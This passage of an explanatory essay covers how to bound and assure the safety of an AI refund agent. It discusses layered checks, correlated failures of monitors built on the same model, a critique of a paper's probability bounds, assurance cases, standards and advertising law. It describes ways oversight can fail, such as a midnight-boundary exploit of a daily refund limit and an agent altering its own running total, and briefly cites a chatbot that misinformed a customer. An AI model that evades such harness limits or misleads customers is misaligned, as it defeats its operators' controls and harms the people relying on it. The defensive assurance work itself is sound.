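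The two numbers also mean different things. One in a million is a calculated chance of failure for each proof, while 5 percent is someone's opinion of how likely a single rule is to be wrong. If the rule is wrong, the error affects every payment of the relevant kind, so it doesn't average out over many payments. Before adding the numbers, the shop has to decide what period they cover. Over 100,000 proofs, the cryptographic risk adds up to as much as 10 percent, which is more than the 5 percent doubt about the rule.

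When parts back each other up, their failure rates can be multiplied only if their mistakes are unrelated. If a bad reply reaches a customer only when two checkers both miss it, and each misses 10 percent of bad replies, then unrelated mistakes give a combined rate of 1 percent. But checkers that use the same language model may miss the same replies, and the combined rate can then be as high as 10 percent.

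### Testing the case for three layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use this kind of reasoning to argue that every safe language-model agent needs at least three separate layers of checks. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three residents and bring water to any who need it. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. Another uses the sensors to decide whether the robot is approved for the current conditions. The last supervises the robot's movements while it acts. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

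No check can use information that doesn't exist yet. The robot can't know whether a resident will step into its path until it is moving. Bensalem and colleagues turn this observation into three requirements and prove that a design presented as having fewer than three stages either breaks at least one of the requirements or actually has three stages.

The conclusion depends on those requirements, which fit the refund agent badly. One requires the plan check to finish before the system observes the world, on the grounds that physical actions are hard to undo. But looking up an order changes nothing, so the harness can safely do it before checking the plan. Another concerns movement that someone has to supervise continuously, which a refund doesn't involve. By the time the harness is about to pay, it has the proposal, the order record and the running totals, and a single check can use all of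 them. Bensalem and colleagues could reply that this check contains several stages. But if every successful single check counts as several, the claim that single checks are insufficient can't be tested.

They have a better case for making the stages visible, because an auditor can measure how often each stage fails only if the system records each result separately. The shop can do this within one check by logging separate results for the order number, the amount and the total.

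The paper also contains a mathematical mistake that would make a system look safer than it is. It gives four formulas for the chance that all three layers work. In its example, they fail in 5, 10 and 8 percent of runs. The union bound therefore guarantees that at least 77 percent of runs are safe. Each pair of layers fails together in 2 percent of runs, and all three in 0.4 percent. The exact result is

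$$1 - (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) + (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02) - 0.004 = 0.826$$

The paper's second formula omits the final 0.004, so its result, 0.830, is higher than the exact value and can't be a lower bound, although the paper calls it one. When all three layers fail in the same run, the first bracket counts that run three times instead of once. Adding back all three pairs cancels all three counts, so the formula counts the run as safe. Adding back only two pairs gives a valid lower bound of 0.81.

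Another formula, which the paper also describes as exact, multiplies the first layer's success rate by each later layer's success rate on runs that passed the earlier layers, giving 0.857. Two exact formulas can't give different answers for the same system, so the inputs must conflict. The rates used for the product imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3 percent of runs, while the other calculation assumes 2 percent. Bensalem and colleagues call all these numbers illustrative and say the formulas can't yet support certificates for real systems, because nobody knows how to estimate the rates reliably from an agent's records.

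### Assurance cases

Some doubts can't be reliably quantified, but an assurance case can address them in writing. It states a claim, argues for it by breaking it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. It also records the remaining doubts, which some engineers call defeaters.

The shop might claim that its refund agent can't cost it more than 5,000 euros in a day. The argument could have four parts:

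1. *The harness orders at most 5,000 euros of refunds a day.* The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
2. *Every payment by the agent goes through the harness.* Only the harness has the payment key, and a security tester has spent a week looking for another route.
3. *The payment service pays each order once.* The shop has compared six months of orders with its bank statements.
4. *The agent can't change the clock or the running total.* The evidence is the access settings and an attempt to change both.

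A reviewer could then raise problems that the proof would not show. If a "day" runs from midnight to midnight, a fraudster could collect 5,000 euros at 23:55 and another 5,000 at 00:05. The shop would have to limit the total over any 24-hour period and repeat the proof. The reviewer might also point out that the claim is about costs but the evidence covers only payments, and an agent can also create costs by making promises. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The shop could narrow its claim to payments or have a person approve every email that promises something.

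An assurance case also shows which checks to repeat after a change. If the supplier replaces the language model, all four parts of this argument still hold, because none depends on how the model behaves. If the shop changes its payment service, it has to compare its orders with its bank statements again.

The reviewer should be independent, because the people who built a system tend to look for evidence that it is safe. Fourteen British servicemen died in 2006 when a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan. The aircraft had a safety case (an assurance case about safety), but the official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that a careful analysis could have revealed the fatal design flaws. A reviewer of the refund agent should be free to choose which attacks to try and see the doubts as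 well as the evidence. The shop should not be able to make the reviewer's fee depend on a favourable result.

### Standards

When a company cites a standard to justify a claim of verifiability, conformity shows only that the company has met the standard's requirements. The international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. Its second part, in the 2022 edition, requires an assurance case to contain a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but sets no requirements for the quality of their contents. A badly argued case can therefore conform to the standard.

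ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It helps developers choose a property, such as whether the output stays the same when the input changes slightly, and a method for proving it. This approach suits image classifiers and control systems with a few sensors. For a language model that reads complaints, the developers would still have to decide for themselves which changes to a text should leave the answer unchanged.

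Aviation regulators ask for more than a proof about a network. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under this guidance, developers describe the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the model works on data it hasn't seen. EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications in November 2025. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn, because evidence about a fixed model may no longer apply once the model changes. The refund agent has the same problem whenever its supplier updates the model.

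None of these documents applies to the shop automatically. ISO standards are voluntary unless a contract or a law refers to them, and the EASA guidance is written for aviation. A claim should also give the edition of the document it cites, because committees revise standards and regulators replace drafts. For example, "Developed according to EASA guidance" could mean the 2024 paper, the 2025 proposal or a later text.

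### Advertising law and the word "verified"

Advertising law does apply to an ordinary shop. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Its 1984 policy statement adds that an advertiser who claims a particular level of support, for example by writing "tests prove", must have at least that level. If the shop advertised a "mathematically proven" limit in March and finished the proof in June, it would have broken this rule, even if the proof succeeded.

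When a claim doesn't say how much support it has, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it's true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable. A claim about a payment limit therefore needs more support than one about an agent's friendly tone. The shop charges in euros, so European rules also matter. EU law on unfair commercial practices allows courts or authorities to require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim.

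The FTC has applied its rule to the accuracy of AI products. In 2025, it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found the detector 53 percent accurate, and the developers had trained the model to classify only academic writing. The settlement prohibits Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence. Workado had not stated which kinds of text the 98 percent figure covered, so buyers were left to assume that it applied to their own.

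The FTC also judges an advertisement by its overall impression, so small print can't correct a misleading headline. This matters for the dispute about the word "verified", which has three main positions.

Under the strictest rule, "verifiable" would apply only where there is a mathematical proof about the named object. The shop then couldn't call its agent verified when it has verified only the harness. The rule would also keep proof distinct from testing, which is useful because a proof covers cases that nobody has tested. But cryptographers have an established use of the word and are unlikely to give it up, and most customers wouldn't know about the rule.

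Others accept the word "verifiable" as long as its scope is stated. Careful engineers already write this way, and the practice works for proofs, tests and signatures. But the scope is easily omitted in public statements, as it was in the keynote about AWS Greenlight.

The most cautious position is to avoid the word "verifiable" in public claims. Keles takes a similar view of "formally verified". One objection is that customers then can't easily tell a company with a proof from one that has only run tests. The company can avoid this by naming the property and then the evidence for it.

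A technical document has room for all seven parts of a claim, so using "verified" with a stated scope does no harm there and saves experts some time. A headline is too short for that, so the shop should use it to state the property itself, "Our software never sends a refund above 200 euros", and link to the proof.
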